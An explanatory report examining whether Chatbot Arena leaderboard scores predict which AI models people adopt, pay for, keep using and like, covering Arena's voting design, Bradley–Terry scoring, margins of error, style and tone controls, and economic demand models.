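# Do Chatbot Arena rankings predict which AI models people use, pay for and like?

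## What Arena measures and what counts as real use

Arena is a public website that ranks AI language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, by its visitors' votes. A visitor types a question, reads answers from two models whose names are hidden, and votes for the better answer. The site calculates a score for each model from millions of these votes and publishes the scores as a leaderboard. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, started the site in 2023 as Chatbot Arena. It later became LMArena and, in January 2026, Arena.

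Most tests of language models are benchmarks, meaning fixed sets of tasks, usually with known answers. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) argues that fixed questions can leak into training data, and that questions with a single right answer miss the open-ended way people use chatbots. Arena's founders wanted a test that could "more accurately mirror real-world usage". Developers now quote their Arena rank when they launch a model, and readers could easily take a high rank to mean that people will choose the model, pay for it and be happy with it. That is a claim about behaviour outside the site, and checking it requires being clear about what a vote records and what "use" means.

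### One battle

Arena calls a single comparison a battle. The site suggests no questions, so the user writes a prompt, and two models from the site's pool answer side by side under the labels A and B. The user can then vote for A or B, call a tie, or mark both answers as bad. Users who cannot decide can keep talking to both models and vote later. The models' names appear only after the vote. Votes cast after the names are visible do not count towards the ranking, according to Zhang (2025), in *LMArena*, a company profile from the investment firm Contrary. Chiang and colleagues also filtered out conversations that mention a model or its maker by name.

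In *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs* (2025), University of Toronto economist Caoui analysed 241,768 battles that Arena had released from two periods, June to August 2024 and April to July 2025. Users picked a winner in 68% of the English-language battles, called a tie in 17% and rejected both answers in 15%. Rejections fell from 19% in the first period to 11% in the second.

Arena conversations average 1.31 turns, where a turn is one prompt and the answers to it, so more than two thirds of battles must have ended after a single turn. Most votes are therefore based only on first replies and give little evidence of how well a model performs over hours of work.

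Since a redesign in May 2025, users have been able to continue a conversation after voting. The site then draws two new models and gives both of them the winning answer as part of the conversation so far. After a tie or a vote against both answers, each new model gets the answer from its own side. Because the pair changes after every vote, even a user who votes many times doesn't stay with one model. In the roughly 140,000 battles that LMArena (2025) released from that spring and summer, about 70% of the votes were the first in their session, though one session had 118 votes.

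### Who votes, and on what

Anyone can vote, and the published data contain almost no information about who does. Chiang and colleagues expected mostly hobbyists and researchers keen to try the latest models, and Caoui similarly describes researchers, engineers and technically minded early adopters. This is plausible, but the battle records are too limited to confirm it. The main fields that LMArena lists for its 2025 release cover the conversation, the vote and some labels for topic and formatting, but not the voter's age, job or country. The 2025 records also don't link one person's sessions, so it is impossible to tell from them whether a voter ever came back.

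Most conversations on the site don't lead to a vote. In June 2026 Arena reported more than 82 million votes and more than 700 million conversations, or roughly one vote for every eight or nine conversations. This is partly because visitors can also chat with a model directly, without comparing it to another. Even so, the people whose votes determine the ranking chose to vote, and they come from a group that had already chosen to visit the site.

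The topics are better documented. Caoui sorted the English-language prompts with the same categories that OpenAI uses for ChatGPT conversations:

| Topic | June–August 2024 | April–July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Information seeking | 33.1% | 40.5% |
| Writing | 23.3% | 14.1% |
| Practical guidance | 10.1% | 19.0% |
| Coding | 14.0% | 13.1% |
| Maths | 11.3% | 4.1% |
| Casual conversation | 4.3% | 3.9% |
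| Other, including multimedia | 4.0% | 5.4% |

The three largest Arena topics overall are also the three largest on ChatGPT. The clear difference is in technical work. Coding and maths make up 21% of the Arena prompts across both periods, while on ChatGPT their share fell from 12% to 5.1% between 2024 and 2025. In the 2025 Arena battles alone, they make up 17%, more than three times their share on ChatGPT.

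Caoui regards this mismatch as the lesser problem, because an analyst can reweight the votes to match the topics ChatGPT's users ask about. Reweighting by topic does not help if Arena's voters and ChatGPT's users would choose differently between the same two answers to the same question. Caoui concedes that Arena's voters may notice small differences in quality or formatting that most people would overlook. The mix of languages has also changed. English accounted for 77% of conversations up to January 2024 and 53% of the battles in Caoui's data, so overall scores from different years reflect different groups of voters.

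### From research project to company

Chatbot Arena began collecting votes in April 2023 as one of several projects at LMSYS, a research group that had also built an open chatbot called Vicuna. In 2024, LMSYS moved it to its own website to give it more independence (*Announcing a New Site for Chatbot Arena*). In April 2025, the founders turned it into a company, Arena Intelligence, which raised $100 million the next month.

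Arena started selling a service named AI Evaluations in September 2025. Customers get detailed analyses of how models fare with Arena's users, along with samples of the underlying feedback. Annualised revenue was about $30 million in January 2026, when SiliconANGLE (2026) reported a further $150 million investment at a valuation of $1.7 billion. By the end of June it had passed $100 million, the chief executive, Angelopoulos, announced in *$100M in eight months*. An annualised figure scales up a short recent period to a full year, so the company had not necessarily earned $100 million. Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, adds that customers pay for what they use and that the income is not recurring. Investors still valued the company at $3.1 billion in October, according to HedgeCo.Net's *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026).

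Some of the companies whose models Arena ranks are almost certainly paying for its evaluation service, AI Evaluations, and they probably supply most of the money, but their share of the $100 million is unknown. LMArena offered the service to "enterprises, model labs, and developers". Felicis, an investment firm with a stake in the company, wrote that the world's leading model developers use it and that demand comes from both labs and other enterprises. Zhang's profile lists OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta as primary customers, but it dates from 11 September 2025, five days before AI Evaluations went on sale, so it cannot show that any of the four has bought the service. None of these sources gives a list of paying customers or divides the revenue between labs and everyone else.

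The arrangement gives Arena a financial reason both to keep labs content and to look impartial. When it became a company, LMArena promised that the leaderboard would never favour or disfavour any provider. Labs can also test unreleased models on the site under code names, which has drawn separate criticism. The revenue is weak evidence of real use, because it shows that buyers find the votes worth studying, perhaps to help improve a model, but not that the public uses the models that win those votes.

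### Four outcomes that a ranking might predict

"Real use" covers at least four things, and a ranking could predict one of them well and another badly.

*Adoption* means that a person or company starts using a model. *Payment* means that someone spends money on it, through a subscription or by the token, the unit of text (often part of a word) in which developers buy model output. *Continued use* means that people still use it weeks or months later. *Reported satisfaction* is how much users say they like it when asked.

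The difference between adoption and payment is the most visible. Caoui cites a Financial Times report that around 5% of ChatGPT's users subscribe. Companies, on the other hand, can pay for licences that their staff don't use. Continued use may reflect quality, but it may also reflect habit, a stored history of past conversations or an unexpired contract. Satisfied users sometimes leave because a rival is cheaper or their employer has switched.

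People don't always prefer the model they use. After OpenAI released GPT-5, a more capable model by the usual tests, it brought back GPT-4o because many users still preferred the older model's style. A count of people moving to GPT-5 would have looked like successful adoption while some of those people were asking for GPT-4o.

Arena ranks individual models, and by July 2025 it had tested 411 of them from 65 providers. Consumers mostly choose a product, such as the ChatGPT app, whose maker decides which models to put in it. Subscription figures therefore describe companies or apps, and anyone comparing them with Arena scores must first decide how to reduce the scores of a company's many models to one number.

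Estimates based on Arena votes can depend a good deal on assumptions about how people choose models. Caoui used the votes to estimate how much consumers gained as models improved between July 2024 and July 2025. With the same votes, the estimated gain is $37.40 per user per month if users pick the best model for each prompt (an extreme form of multi-homing, the use of several competing models at once), and $52.90 if each user commits to one company for everything. Because nobody pays on Arena, Caoui had to set the dollar scale with a survey estimate that the average American user got $98 of value a month from language models in 2024.

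### What kind of evidence a vote is

Researchers who study measurement say that two measures have *convergent validity* when they are meant to capture the same thing and their results agree. For example, two thermometers in one room should give similar readings. If they don't, at least one is measuring something besides the temperature.

Arena's founders ran an early test of this sort. They had Berkeley graduate students blindly judge answers from random battles between GPT-4-Turbo and one of two weaker models, checking facts with a search engine and spending three to five minutes on each. The students agreed with the original voters in 73% to 83% of cases, and with one another in 79% to 90%. Chiang and colleagues attributed most of the gap to voters who missed factual errors. The votes therefore track careful judgement fairly well, at least when one model is much stronger than the other.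 But both groups were choosing between two answers, so the test doesn't show whether people adopt, pay for or stay with the models that give better ones.

A correlation between Arena scores and use would also need careful interpretation. Across several hundred models, many of them small or out of date, almost any sensible measure of quality will roughly match popularity, since hardly anyone uses the models at the bottom. A harder test is whether scores predict use among the handful of leading models that buyers seriously choose between. The leaderboard may also affect use. If companies advertise a first place and customers respond, the ranking predicts use partly because it increases use of the top model.

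Economists also distinguish between stated and revealed preferences. A *stated preference* is what people say they want or would do, as in a survey. A *revealed preference* is what an observer infers from their actual choices, typically ones that require them to spend money or time or give up an alternative. Economists tend to trust revealed preferences more, because it is easy to say in a survey that you would pay for something.

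Caoui classes Arena votes as revealed preferences, and there is a fair case for this. Voters compare two real answers to their own question instead of rating a hypothetical product. The site also chooses which models to compare and gives both the same prompt, so the votes avoid a problem with usage records, where one model's users may differ from another's in many ways.

An Arena vote has little consequence for the voter. Voting is free, both answers stay readable afterwards, and someone who votes for a model ten times need never use it again. Since the 2025 redesign, the winning answer has shaped the rest of the conversation, but this only matters to people who continue it. A vote is probably best thought of as a sincere opinion about two texts, better grounded than most survey answers but much less of a commitment than a purchase.

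Arena voters also don't see much of what drives a purchase, such as price. They can pick an answer they slightly prefer for free, whereas a company that processes millions of documents may find the second-best model good enough at a fifth of the price. Speed is harder to classify, because voters do wait for answers. Caoui finds that voters like reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before replying, less than the models' benchmark results would suggest, and attributes this to the delay. This is an interpretation, because the battle data don't include response times.

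Arena's design also leaves out other influences on which model people use. Both answers appear in the same interface, so a model gets no credit for a well-made app. A new conversation starts with no memory of the user, while a commercial chatbot may remember the user's job, family and unfinished projects, and switching gets harder the longer it has done so. Arena deliberately hides the models' names to stop voters from rewarding a reputation. This makes the test of the answers fairer but less like the market, where people often pick the name they know. Arena also doesn't account for integration with other software. Google has built Gemini into its search engine and Gmail, and someone who uses it there to draft a reply may never have compared it with another model.

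## How votes become scores, and what a score gap implies about choice

### From wins and losses to strengths

A raw count of wins would be a poor way to rank models, because a model that has mostly met weak opponents will win more often than an equally good one that has mostly met strong ones. Arena corrects for this with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model from 1952 that analysts also apply to sports such as tennis and basketball. It gives each competitor a single number, its strength, and assumes that the odds between two competitors depend only on their strengths. If model A has strength a and model B has strength b, A wins with probability a/(a + b). A model three times as strong as its opponent should therefore win three battles in four. Chiang and colleagues write the same rule using ξ, the natural logarithm of strength:

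P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(ξB − ξA))

The leaderboard uses a different unit, borrowed from chess. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, give the conversion: a score is 400 times the base-10 logarithm of strength, plus a constant. If d is A's score minus B's, the formula becomes

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A 400-point lead over another model means ten-to-one odds of beating it in a vote. The predictions depend only on the differences between scores, so adding 100 points to every score would not change them.

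Arena estimates the strengths by maximum likelihood, which means finding the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable under the formula. In the simplest version of the fit, each model's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. A vote between two models can also shift the scores of other models, because each model's estimate depends on the estimated strengths of its opponents.

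The site doesn't show all pairs equally often. Arena's April 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, allows new and leading models to appear more often than others. Arena compensates by giving less weight to each battle between models that meet often, so the most common pairings don't dominate the fit. The policy also requires a model to have at least 1,000 votes before it joins the board.

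In its first months, Arena used the Elo system from chess, which updates both ratings after every game and so gives recent games more weight. That suits players who improve with practice. Because the ratings fluctuated and most language models stay the same after release, Chiang and colleagues switched in December 2023 to a Bradley–Terry fit, which uses all the votes at once and ignores their order. This method assumes that each model is fixed, but companies can change a hosted model without notice. Arena at first combined two versions of GPT-4 under one name. When the team separated them, the March 2023 version scored 1201 and the June version 1152, a gap that implies a 57% win rate for the older one.

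Giving each model one strength also can't represent a circle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, and it averages a model's wins at coding with its losses at poetry. Chiang and colleagues note that statisticians can still calculate valid margins of error when the formula doesn't hold exactly. The score is then the best single-number summary of a model's results, but the real win rate for a particular pair may differ from the predicted one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), an audit of Arena, also points out that old comparisons become a poor guide to current performance as the site retires models and users' questions change.

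### Ties and margins of error

About a third of the English-language battles that Caoui analysed ended without a winner, an outcome that the basic Bradley–Terry model does not include. Since 2023, Arena has counted a tie as half a win and half a loss for each model. Chen and colleagues do the same with votes that both answers are bad. Under this convention, the two models' scores are pulled closer together whether a user finds both answers excellent or both useless.

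A tie may depend more on the question than on the models. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (2025) finds that ties are more common on very easy questions and on questions with an objective answer, where two models of different quality can both be right. Rating systems predicted the results of battles better when they ignored ties in calculating scores.

Arena has since added votes that can't end in a tie. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the site began turning 10% of its direct chats into battles between two random models in March 2026, and the votes have counted towards the scores since May. Only a choice of A or B counts, and Arena discards the battle if the user skips the vote. Arena found that these users favoured the answer on the left and models from the same developer as the one used earlier in the conversation. It added terms to the fit to correct for both habits.

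The board shows a margin of error beside each score. The sample code that LMArena released with its ranking software calculates 95% confidence intervals. If Arena repeatedly collected new sets of votes from the same kind of visitors, about 95% of the intervals would contain the score that an unlimited number of such votes would produce. The interval accounts only for chance variation in which votes came in, so it would be just as narrow if Arena's visitors had quite different tastes from the public.

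Arena uses the intervals to give each model a "rank spread", which runs from its best possible rank to its worst. The best is one plus the number of models whose whole interval lies above its own. The worst is one plus the number of other models whose interval reaches above the bottom of its own.

### What an 18-point gap means

On the board for 31 August to 6 September 2026, for example, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led with 1507 points, plus or minus 5, from 27,189 votes. Kimi K3 Max, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was twelfth with 1489, also plus or minus 5, from 18,090 votes. These figures come from the September edition of *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary of Arena's rankings by the Chinese technology site IT之家.

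For a gap of 18 points, 10^(−18/400) is about 0.902, and 1/1.902 is about 0.526. The leader should therefore win about 52.6% of decided battles against the model in twelfth place. Other gaps work out as follows:

| Gap in points | Stronger model wins | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50.3% | 1.01 to 1 |
| 18 | 52.6% | 1.11 to 1 |
| 50 | 57.1% | 1.33 to 1 |
| 100 | 64.0% | 1.78 to 1 |
| 200 | 76.0% | 3.16 to 1 |
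| 400 | 90.9% | 10 to 1 |

If the fit leaves ties out, 52.6% is the share of decided battles the leader would win. If ties count as half a win, it is the leader's average result over all battles. In that second case, if 32 of every 100 battles had no winner, as in Caoui's sample, the leader would win about 37 and lose about 31. Either way, a user who compared the two models blind would often prefer the lower-ranked one.

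The gap is 18 points, plus or minus 7 if the errors in the two scores are independent, which corresponds to a win rate between 51.6% and 53.6%. The order of the models in between is even less certain. By the rounded figures on the September board, Claude Fable 5's rank spread runs from first to at least sixth, and Kimi K3 Max could be as high as fifth. Arena calls two models tied if their rank spreads overlap, so even first and twelfth place would be tied, although their confidence intervals don't touch.

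The top scores were a little more spread out in November. According to the later edition of IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 1527 points in the week of 16 to 22 November, followed by two other versions of Gemini 4 at 1520 and 1513. But the models in seventh to tenth place were within two points of one another. Even the 24-point gap between first and seventh place implies that the leader would beat the seventh-place model only 53.4% of the time.

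### From a win rate to a market share

An 18-point lead doesn't imply any particular market share. This would be true even if votes captured everything users care about, so that price, habit and brand made no difference, because the share also depends on how people turn many small preferences into a choice.

At one extreme, users pick whichever answer looks better on each prompt, so the market works like a very long series of battles. The leader gets 52.6% of the prompts and its rival 47.4%, a ratio of about 1.11. With a 100-point lead, the ratio is still only 1.78.

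Extending this to more than two models also requires assuming that the odds between two options stay the same whatever else is available, which economists call Luce's choice axiom. Each model's share is then proportional to its strength. For the ten leading models on the September board, the predicted shares are nearly equal, from 10.5% for first place to 9.6% for tenth. The same calculation gives Anthropic 71% of the market, largely because seven of the ten models are versions of Claude.

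That last figure shows why the axiom is doubtful. People who like one version of Claude may well regard another as a substitute, and a company can't keep gaining customers by listing near-copies of its own product. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) tested the axiom on 1.8 million Arena votes. Votes between versions of one model were 1.37 times as decisive as the Bradley–Terry model predicts, probably because voters compare near-copies on the few details in which they differ. For other models from the same lab, the factor was 1.12. In a separate test, language models judged three answers at a time, and a near-copy took votes mostly from the model it resembled. This result bears most directly on market share, but the judges weren't human and the effect was weaker within single prompts. Correcting for these effects barely changes the order of the leaderboard,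 so they matter more for predicting market shares than for reading ranks.

At the other extreme, users try both models for a while, form an overall impression and settle on one for every prompt. If everyone has the same 52.6% chance of preferring the leader's answer to any prompt, a user who kept score over 100 prompts would have about a 70% chance of finding the leader ahead. Over 1,000 prompts the chance is about 95%, and with enough prompts it approaches certainty. If users average over many prompts and agree on which model is slightly better, the leader takes the whole market.

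Nobody can tell from the score which of these outcomes to expect, or even whether people agree. Suppose 1,000 people each vote once on this pair. In a like-minded population, everyone has the same 52.6% chance of preferring the leader on any given prompt. In a divided population, 526 people always prefer the leader and 474 always prefer its rival. Both populations would split about 526 to 474, which gives the same 18-point gap. But after long experience with both models, everyone in the like-minded population would prefer the leader, while only 526 people in the divided one would.

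Researchers could separate these cases if they saw the same people judge the same pair many times, but very little data of this kind exists. The battle log that Chen and colleagues used has more than 1.2 million votes on pairs of unchanged models, and it labels each voter with a code derived from the voter's network address. Only 3,437 combinations of voter and pair appear again more than a month apart. Without such records, Caoui has to assume one case or the other in a demand model built on Arena votes.

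Real users also face prices, which differ far more than these win rates do. In September, Claude Fable 5 cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, while Kimi K3 Max cost $3 and $15.

### How few votes can change first place

A handful of votes can decide which model ranks first, which would matter a great deal if the best model took the whole market. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, looked for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change the top of a ranking. Trying every combination would take too long, so they estimated how much each vote affected the gap between two models, removed the most influential votes and refitted the scores to confirm the change.

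When two votes were removed from a public set of 57,477 Arena votes, GPT-4-0125-preview lost first place to GPT-4-1106-preview, an earlier version of the same OpenAI model. Removing three votes changed which models made the top five. In both votes that decided first place, a user had preferred a much weaker model, ranked 43rd or 45th, to GPT-4-1106-preview. Such upsets have a large effect because the formula gives them a low probability, so they lower the losing model's score more than a loss to an equally rated model would.

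Huang and colleagues ran the same check on other rankings:

| Data | Votes or games | Removals that changed first place | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena, text | 57,477 | 2 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball | 109,892 | 17 | 0.016% |
| Arena, images | 29,845 | 28 | 0.09% |
| Arena, web development | 10,501 | 18 | 0.17% |
| Arena, search | 24,469 | 61 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench, human judges | 3,355 | 92 | 2.74% |

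The ranking from MT-bench, a set of 80 prepared questions with expert judges, was much more stable. Huang and colleagues suggest that the careful questions and expert judges explain this. Another likely reason is that MT-bench compared only six models, which may have been further apart in quality.

This finding describes the worst case, because the researchers picked out the two votes that mattered most. Losing two votes at random would almost never change the leader. The two models were also nearly tied, so swapping them would barely change the predicted win rate. A swap like this matters to a company that advertises first place and to any prediction based on rank alone, but it matters much less to a prediction based on the size of the score gap. Margins of error don't fully protect against the problem. Huang and colleagues also found cases in which a model was the sole leader even after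 allowing for those margins, but lost that position when a few votes were removed.

People can also manipulate the ranking deliberately by casting dishonest votes.

### Rising standards among voters

Arena scores compare models with one another, so they don't show whether people find any of them good enough. Chen and colleagues investigated this using Arena's button for rejecting both answers. They kept the 1,260,967 blind votes from May 2023 to August 2024 that compared two unchanging models, either dated versions that a company had promised not to alter or open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. They then followed each of the 2,231 pairs of models over time. Since the models stayed the same, a change in the verdicts had to come from the voters, their prompts or the way the site served the models.

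For the same pair, the share of votes rejecting both answers rose steadily, by 1.71 percentage points a month (standard error 0.18), from an average of 17.1%. Fourteen pairs had at least 50 votes in both an early period in 2023 and a later one in 2024. This share rose for all of them, and from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

The rise was still 1.63 points a month after the researchers adjusted for the language, subject and difficulty of the prompts, which makes harder questions a less likely explanation. For easy, single-turn questions in English, it was 1.30 points a month. The rise also persisted within periods when the site's design didn't change. It persisted among models whose answers stayed the same length, which makes hidden changes in how companies ran those models a less likely cause. The log contains no prompt text, so these checks may have missed some change in the questions.

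A change in who was voting explains at most part of the rise. Among 24,508 voter codes that appeared over at least a month, rejections of the same pairs increased by 1.90 points a month. Newcomers who arrived later were also harsher on their first recorded vote. A voter code can cover several people who share a network, so this is imperfect evidence about individuals. Still, both results suggest that people used to better models expected more. The votes can't show whether these people had raised their standards or become better at spotting flaws.

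Voters' choices between the two answers were much more stable. From January to August 2024, the stronger model's share of decided battles didn't change on average (0.00 points a month, with a standard error of 0.13), while rejections rose by about 14 points. The share was less stable in 2023, when it fell by as much as 9.4 points in the first months, which had few votes, before settling. Preferences between models may therefore be stable enough to support a ranking even while satisfaction with the same models is falling.

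Rising standards can still shrink the gaps between scores if rejections count as ties. Suppose the stronger of two models always wins two thirds of decided battles. If 70% of battles have a winner, the gap between the models' scores is about 83 points. If voters become pickier and only 56% have a winner, the gap falls to about 66 points, even though nobody has changed their mind about which model is better. That 17-point drop is almost as large as the gap between first and twelfth place in September 2026.

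Over the same period, the models on Arena improved enough that a typical one from August 2024 would be expected to score about 78% against a typical one from May 2023. Yet the share of all battles in which voters rejected both answers rose slightly, from 19.4% to 20.6%. A company could therefore improve its model a great deal and keep its rank without making its users more satisfied.

It isn't clear whether standards have kept rising at this pace. Caoui found fewer rejections in mid-2025 than a year earlier, which may mean that models had improved faster than people's standards rose. But those figures cover a changing set of models and voters, so they can't be compared directly with the results for fixed pairs.

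## How length, formatting and tone affect votes

Arena voters judge whole answers, so a model can win votes by being right or thorough, but also by writing at length, adding headings or sounding friendly. In August 2024, GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model, ranked ten places above Anthropic's much larger Claude 3 Opus, although users' anecdotal reports favoured Anthropic's models. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) attributed part of this ranking to length and formatting.

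A model's Arena score will overstate how much people like it after a month if long, neatly formatted answers only make a good first impression. But if length and formatting make answers more useful, a score that ignores them will predict people's choices less well.

### How style control works

Style control is a version of the Arena score that statistically removes the effect of length and formatting. LMSYS counted four things in every answer: tokens, headers, passages in bold and lists. For each feature, the researchers took the difference between the two answers and divided it by their sum. An answer of 520 tokens against one of 500 gets 20/1,020, or about 0.02, while 40 tokens against 20 gets 20/60, or about 0.33. The same 20 extra tokens therefore count for much more between short answers. The researchers then rescaled the four results to make them comparable and added them to the Bradley–Terry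 formula:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(ξA − ξB + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄))

As before, ξ is the logarithm of a model's strength. Each z is the difference between the two answers on one feature, and each γ is the weight that voters appear to give that feature. The fit estimates all the strengths and the four weights together, so a model that tends to win with long answers gets less credit for those wins. The new strengths become the style-controlled scores.

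LMSYS fitted the formula with different sets of features and got these weights:

| Features included | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

Length matters most by far. If the rescaling sets one standard deviation to 1, as is usual, length's weight of 0.249 means an answer one standard deviation longer than its rival would win 56% of battles between equally strong models. That advantage equals about 43 Arena points, more than twice the gap between first and twelfth place in September 2026. The same increase in lists equals about 5 points.

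The weights for formatting depend on whether the formula includes length. Answers with many lists also tend to be long, so when LMSYS left length out, the weight on lists more than tripled. It is therefore risky to treat any single weight as the effect of changing that feature alone.

The adjustment changed many ranks in August 2024, both overall and on "hard prompts", Arena's category for more demanding questions:

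| Model | Overall rank | With style control | Hard-prompt rank | With style control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o-latest | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 5 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 10 | 14 | 7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 11 | 4 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 18 | 5 | 13 |

Adjusting the rankings for style moved two small models, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini, below most of the leading models and moved Anthropic's models up. ChatGPT-4o-latest stayed first, so style explained little of its lead.

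The fit can separate length from strength only because a model's answers vary in length. If Claude's answers were always shorter than a rival's by the same proportion, no one could tell from their battles whether Claude lost because its answers were shorter or because they were worse. The estimate of length's effect depends largely on whether a model does better than usual when its answer is unusually long compared with its opponent's.

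### Tone, emoji and the current default

In April 2025, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* extended the method to tone. It used Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to sort answers into five classes, from very negative to very positive, and added these labels and the number of emoji to the formula. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 rose in the resulting ranking, while Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell. Meta had customised that version to appeal to human voters, according to an Arena statement that Willison (2025) reproduced.

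Length still had the largest weight, at 0.238. The weights for tone ranged from −0.043 for negative answers to 0.029 for very positive ones, and the weight for emoji was close to zero.

The effect looks larger in the raw win rates, where very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. These figures don't adjust for length or for which models wrote the answers, so part of the advantage may come from better models that happened to sound more cheerful. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones 54% of the time. Arena suggested that some users had asked to be insulted, with prompts such as "Roast me", and preferred the model that complied.

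Style control is now the default on the main text leaderboard, according to an October 2026 snapshot on LLM Reference, a site that tracks model rankings. Arena publishes its text, vision, search and document rankings with and without style control. In August 2025, Arena went back to the plain Bradley–Terry score as the default for search after noticing that style affected votes differently there.

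The default text score probably doesn't adjust for tone, so a model can probably still gain points by sounding enthusiastic. LMArena planned to extend sentiment control to every category, but that change doesn't appear in Arena's changelog for July 2025 to October 2026, and the only label on the default view in the snapshot is "style control".

The gap between two models' style-controlled scores predicts how often one would beat the other if their answers matched in length and formatting. The September 2026 scores used earlier to calculate win rates probably came from the default board, which controls for style. If so, the 52.6% win rate for first place against twelfth applies to answers of matching style, and the actual rate could be higher or lower, depending on how the two models write.

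### A model in which tastes vary

Style control gives a bulleted list the same weight regardless of who is voting and what they asked. In his economic analysis of Arena votes, Caoui let that weight vary with both the voter and the question. He collected 241,768 battles, of which 128,850 were in English. His main estimates use 85,257 of the English battles, covering 70 models. Most of the English battles he left out were either ties or part of the 10% of battles he set aside for testing.

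Caoui measured each answer's length, formatting and reading difficulty, and had a language model label its tone and whether it sounded assertive, neutral or tentative. Between summer 2024 and summer 2025, the average answer grew from 563 to 995 tokens and from 6 bold passages to 18. The share of answers with a table rose from 2% to 10%, and the share with emoji rose from 2% to 15%. Style also varied by company. Models from xAI and Google wrote the longest answers. Anthropic's models wrote short answers and almost never used tables, while OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini used them in roughly 30% to 40% of answers.

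His model assumes that each answer gives the voter some amount of *utility*, the economist's term for how much a person values an option:

U = a·S + b·C + q + ε

S stands for the style of the answer, and C for the capabilities of the model that wrote it, such as its benchmark results. q covers any quality of the model that Caoui didn't measure, and ε is chance. The tastes a and b each consist of an average, an adjustment for the prompt and an adjustment for the voter.

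The voter picks the answer with more utility, unless both fall below a minimum standard, in which case the voter rejects both. If V is the utility of an answer without the chance element, the probability of a vote for A is

P(A) = e^VA / (1 + e^VA + e^VB)

The 1 in the denominator represents rejecting both answers. For a given voter and prompt, the odds of choosing A over B are the same as in a Bradley–Terry model with style terms, so this extends Arena's own method.

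To adjust for the prompt, Caoui turned each prompt into an embedding, a list of 3,072 numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. He then used a statistical technique called partial least squares to reduce each list to three numbers, chosen to best predict which features voters reward. To adjust for the voter, he assumed that tastes follow a bell curve and estimated its width.

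The table gives the results from his version with a single benchmark index. An effect of 0.1 would turn an even contest into a 52.5% win rate. The last column is calculated from the first two, assuming the bell curve is right.

| Feature | Average effect | Spread between people | Implied share who like it |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1,200 more tokens | 0.69 | 1.10 | 74% |
| About 26 more bold passages | 0.10 | 0.68 | 56% |
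| Contains a table | 0.21 | 0.85 | 60% |
| Contains emoji | 0.09 | 1.18 | 53% |
| Positive tone, compared with neutral | 0.05 | 0.43 | 55% |
| Negative tone, compared with neutral | −0.34 | 0.42 | 21% |
| Assertive wording, compared with neutral | −0.04 | 0.30 | 44% |
| Tentative wording, compared with neutral | −0.22 | 0.26 | 20% |
| Benchmark index 10 points higher (out of 100) | 0.34 | 0.08 | Nearly everyone |

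Length again has the largest effect of any style feature. Another 1,200 tokens appeal to a voter with average tastes about as much as 20 more points on the benchmark index. This estimate depends on the method, though, and the effect of length is only 0.09 in a simpler version that assumes everyone has the same tastes.

The effect of a positive tone also falls, from 0.18 in the simpler version to 0.05 in the one that lets tastes vary with the prompt and the person. Some of the apparent preference for cheerful answers may therefore come from the kinds of questions that tend to get them. People disagree strongly about emoji, which 53% would like and 47% would dislike, so the average effect is small. This split could also explain why Arena's own weight for emoji was close to zero.

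The evidence for the benchmark result is weaker than the number of votes suggests. Caoui first estimated one overall quality figure for each model, then compared those figures with the models' capabilities. The average effect of benchmark scores therefore comes from comparing 70 models, and models that do well on benchmarks may also be better in ways he didn't measure.

### Agreement on capability, disagreement on style

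Caoui finds that people mostly agree on how much capability matters for a given task, but that its importance changes from one task to another. When his model splits the benchmarks by subject, the effect of knowledge scores has a spread of 0.045 between people and 0.09 to 0.12 between prompts on the same broad topic. For coding scores, the spread is 0.025 between people and about 0.15 to 0.18 between prompts. Better coding scores raise a model's chance of winning votes on maths and coding prompts, but lower it on at least half of the writing, casual and information-seeking prompts. Caoui suggests that training a model to code may make it less fluent in other tasks.

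For style the pattern is reversed, and the effects vary more between people than between prompts on the same topic. The effect of including a table has a spread of 0.97 between people and 0.19 to 0.30 between prompts. For bold text, the spreads are 0.62 and at most 0.09. Two people who ask the same question may therefore want answers that look quite different.

Caoui's estimates suggest that the 52.6% win rate discussed earlier comes from a population that is partly like-minded and partly divided, because voters agree about capability but disagree about style. A model with a large lead in capability should eventually win over almost everyone. But if two models are about equally capable and differ mainly in how they write, a small gap in their scores could hide two groups with firm and opposite preferences. Each model could then keep its own loyal users, and the ranking would be little help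 in predicting which one a particular person will choose.

However, Caoui has little data to support a claim about individuals. The battles come from 164,754 users or sessions, an average of about 1.5 battles each, so he has to infer differences in taste partly from how win rates change with the opponent. Suppose a large, slow model wins equally often against a small, fast rival and a large, slow one, and then becomes larger still. If everyone had the same tastes, its win rate should rise equally against both. If the gains differ, people probably differ in how much they care about speed.

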